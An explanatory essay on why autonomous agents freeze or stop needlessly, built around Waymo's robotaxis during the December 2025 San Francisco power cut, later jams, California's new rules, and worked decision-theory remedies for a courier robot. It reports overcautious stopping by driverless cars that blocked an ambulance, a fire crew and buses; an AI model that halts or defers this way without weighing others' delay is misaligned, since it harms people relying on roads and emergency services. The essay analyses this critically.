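A robot can rely much less on cooperation when it can't identify what it faces, because the object could be a pedestrian, who usually steps aside, or a bollard, which never will. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that doesn't assume cooperation. The robot predicts where nearby pedestrians will be, works out which of them could cause it to freeze, and steers around the zone where that could happen before reaching it. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper notes that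 avoiding freezing altogether in denser crowds is difficult without people's cooperation. The courier robot could treat an unidentified object similarly, by moving to the other side of the pavement while it still has room.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Their rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

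In some cases, however, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed and waited at the junction for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. The power cut therefore tested how the cars ask for help more than whether they recognise what they perceive.

Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a timeline in a filing dated 30 January. Its cars had few problems in the first hours, but at about 5 pm requests began to rise far above their usual number, and answers slowed. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others retrieved it in the rest.

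The 1,593 stops don't measure how often cars failed at dark signals. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as congestion, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help.

An example with invented figures shows why the trouble came on so quickly. If remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and cars send 15, the assistants keep up. If cars send 80, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait half an hour. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog. A real fleet of 829 cars could not send 80 requests a minute for long, because a waiting car doesn't send another request, but most of the fleet would be standing still by the time requests slowed.

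The delay in clearing a backlog may help explain the city's incident records. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reported incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides.

Some of these stops seriously disrupted other people's work. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a bus by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it also thinks its busy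 staff missed some incidents.

### Changes and criticism

Waymo told the regulator that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests.

Critics thought the problem went beyond dark signals. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that driverless-car companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. To clear such a jam, particular cars must be freed first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. SFMTA asked regulators to require every company to have an emergency plan suited to its fleet size and to test it with public agencies on request.

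Smith also argues that a car may not deserve to be called fully driverless if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. The industry classifies a car as "level 4" only if it can reach a safe condition without a person's help. Smith would arguably put a car that pauses this way at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

Outsiders can't easily judge how close a fleet is to running out of help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all the cars were on the road, that would allow each of them 1.4 minutes of help per hour. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help.

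The help a car asks for can also be wrong. The same report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. So asking less often doesn't always make a car less safe.

Officials responded in 2026 mainly with new rules. Under the regulations announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request from local officials. Companies now also have to report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. The DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department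 of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

The state's Public Utilities Commission, which had questioned Waymo about the outage, published a proposed decision, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), in September. It covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, but has no section on what went wrong in December.

The changes for power cuts did not prevent other jams. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks. The mayor said the manual override for public-safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic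 jams. Flooded streets can be dangerous, so stopping may have been right for each car even though the stops together blocked traffic.

### Needless braking

A stop can cause a crash as well as a delay. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 7 metres per second squared for something harmless. A driver following at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the car in front had slowed at only 2 metres per second squared, the following driver, still braking at 7, would have needed just over 3 metres.

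The California State Assembly's paper describes a federal investigation of Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and that drivers behind had hit them. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software to fix the fault. The paper also cites research finding that 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. This is weaker evidence, because presumably some of those cars had braked for good reason and some of the drivers behind were not paying attention.

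California's new rules should provide better data. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, a company must report any braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. The report must include the type of object that triggered the braking, which could help engineers estimate how often an unidentified object is a real danger. But this requirement covers only cars with a testing permit, so the public will learn less about commercial fleets.

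Simply suppressing such braking is dangerous, as Uber's one-second pause in Tempe showed.

### Remedies and what they cost

A designer can't solve the problem just by making an agent bolder. In the same week as the November floods, California's motor-vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department's regulations use that term for a substantial likelihood of severe injury, not for blocked traffic. Waymo thus faced complaints about both excessive caution and danger.

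The simplest remedy is to slow down instead of stopping. Suppose all 204 of the courier robot's flags are for patches of ground, and 4 of these are holes while the rest are firm or soft in the usual proportion. Its total payoffs for the day, with ordinary holes and with the open manholes described earlier, are as follows.

| Response to every flag | Ordinary holes | Open manholes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1,760 | −2,160 |
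| Creep | 1,336 | 160 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary holes, creeping earns 424 units a day less than crossing but far more than waiting. With manholes, creeping is the only act that earns anything. Slowing down is less useful if the robot can't recognise the danger even up close, and it can be harmful if something is moving towards the robot.

Another remedy is to limit how long the agent waits for an answer. In the courier example, an answer is worth 1.285 units when *q* is 0.05, and each minute of waiting loses 1 unit, so the robot should ask only if it expects an answer within about 77 seconds. When *q* is 0.30, an answer is worth 3.69 units, so it can wait almost four minutes. In the queue with a half-hour wait, it shouldn't ask in either case. Each request also delays every later one by three seconds, so a robot that considers only its own wait will ask too often.

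The designer still has to decide what the agent does if no human answers in time. Several companies told Senator Markey that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. His office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without help, which may be impossible in a traffic jam. Other agents shouldn't go ahead by default. For example, a software agent shouldn't send a user's bitcoin to a doubtful address because the user took ten minutes to reply.

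Lawmakers can set time limits too. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the state's Senate Bill 1246 would have required companies to clear an obstruction within 5 minutes if the car could drive and 30 minutes if it needed towing or staff. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. A car that blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes would not incur this fine.

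The designer can use such a fine to estimate part of the cost of stopping. If one stop in 1,000 leads to the full fine, the average stop costs $10 in fines. If only one stop in 51 is useful, each useful stop has to prevent more than $510 of harm to make up for the fines alone.

A designer could also cap the number of needless stops. Suppose a stricter test for flagging cuts the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.5%. Needless stops fall from 200 a day to 50, but the detector catches only three of the five dangers instead of four. The robot then makes 53 stops a day instead of 204. The looser test's 151 extra stops avert one more harm, so they are worth making only if that harm is more than 151 times as bad as a stop. If a harm is 100 times as bad, and a stop counts as one unit, the looser setting gains 196 units a day and the stricter one gains 247. Both are better than never stopping, but the stricter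 one is the better choice.

A cap works badly if the agent enforces it by ignoring flags after reaching its daily limit. False flags come in clusters, for example when fog or a power cut makes everything look strange, and real dangers are probably more common then too. It would be safer to alert staff when the number of flags suddenly rises, as Waymo now does with requests about dark traffic signals.

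The most direct remedy is to let the threshold depend on the stakes. The agent should stop when

chance that the flag is correct > *c*/*H*

Suppose failing to stop for a real danger is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. If stopping on an empty side street delays only the robot, by one minute, the robot should stop when the chance of danger is above 0.1%. At a busy junction, where stopping delays 30 people by a minute each, the threshold is 3%. If one flag in 51 (about 2%) is correct, the robot should stop on the side street but proceed through the junction, preferably slowly.

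This is expected utility again, so it requires estimates of the chance of danger and the size of the harm. It works only if *c* includes the delay to other people. If a company counts only its own lost fares, its cars will stop too readily where they block ambulances and buses. The calculation must also cover the whole fleet, because 50 cars stopped at neighbouring junctions can do far more than 50 times the damage of one.

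As a last resort, the operator can withdraw the agents, as Waymo did during the power cut. Some San Franciscans want driverless cars kept off the streets during all large events. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that this might work briefly but not permanently, because people such as night-shift janitors and emergency-room staff still have to travel.
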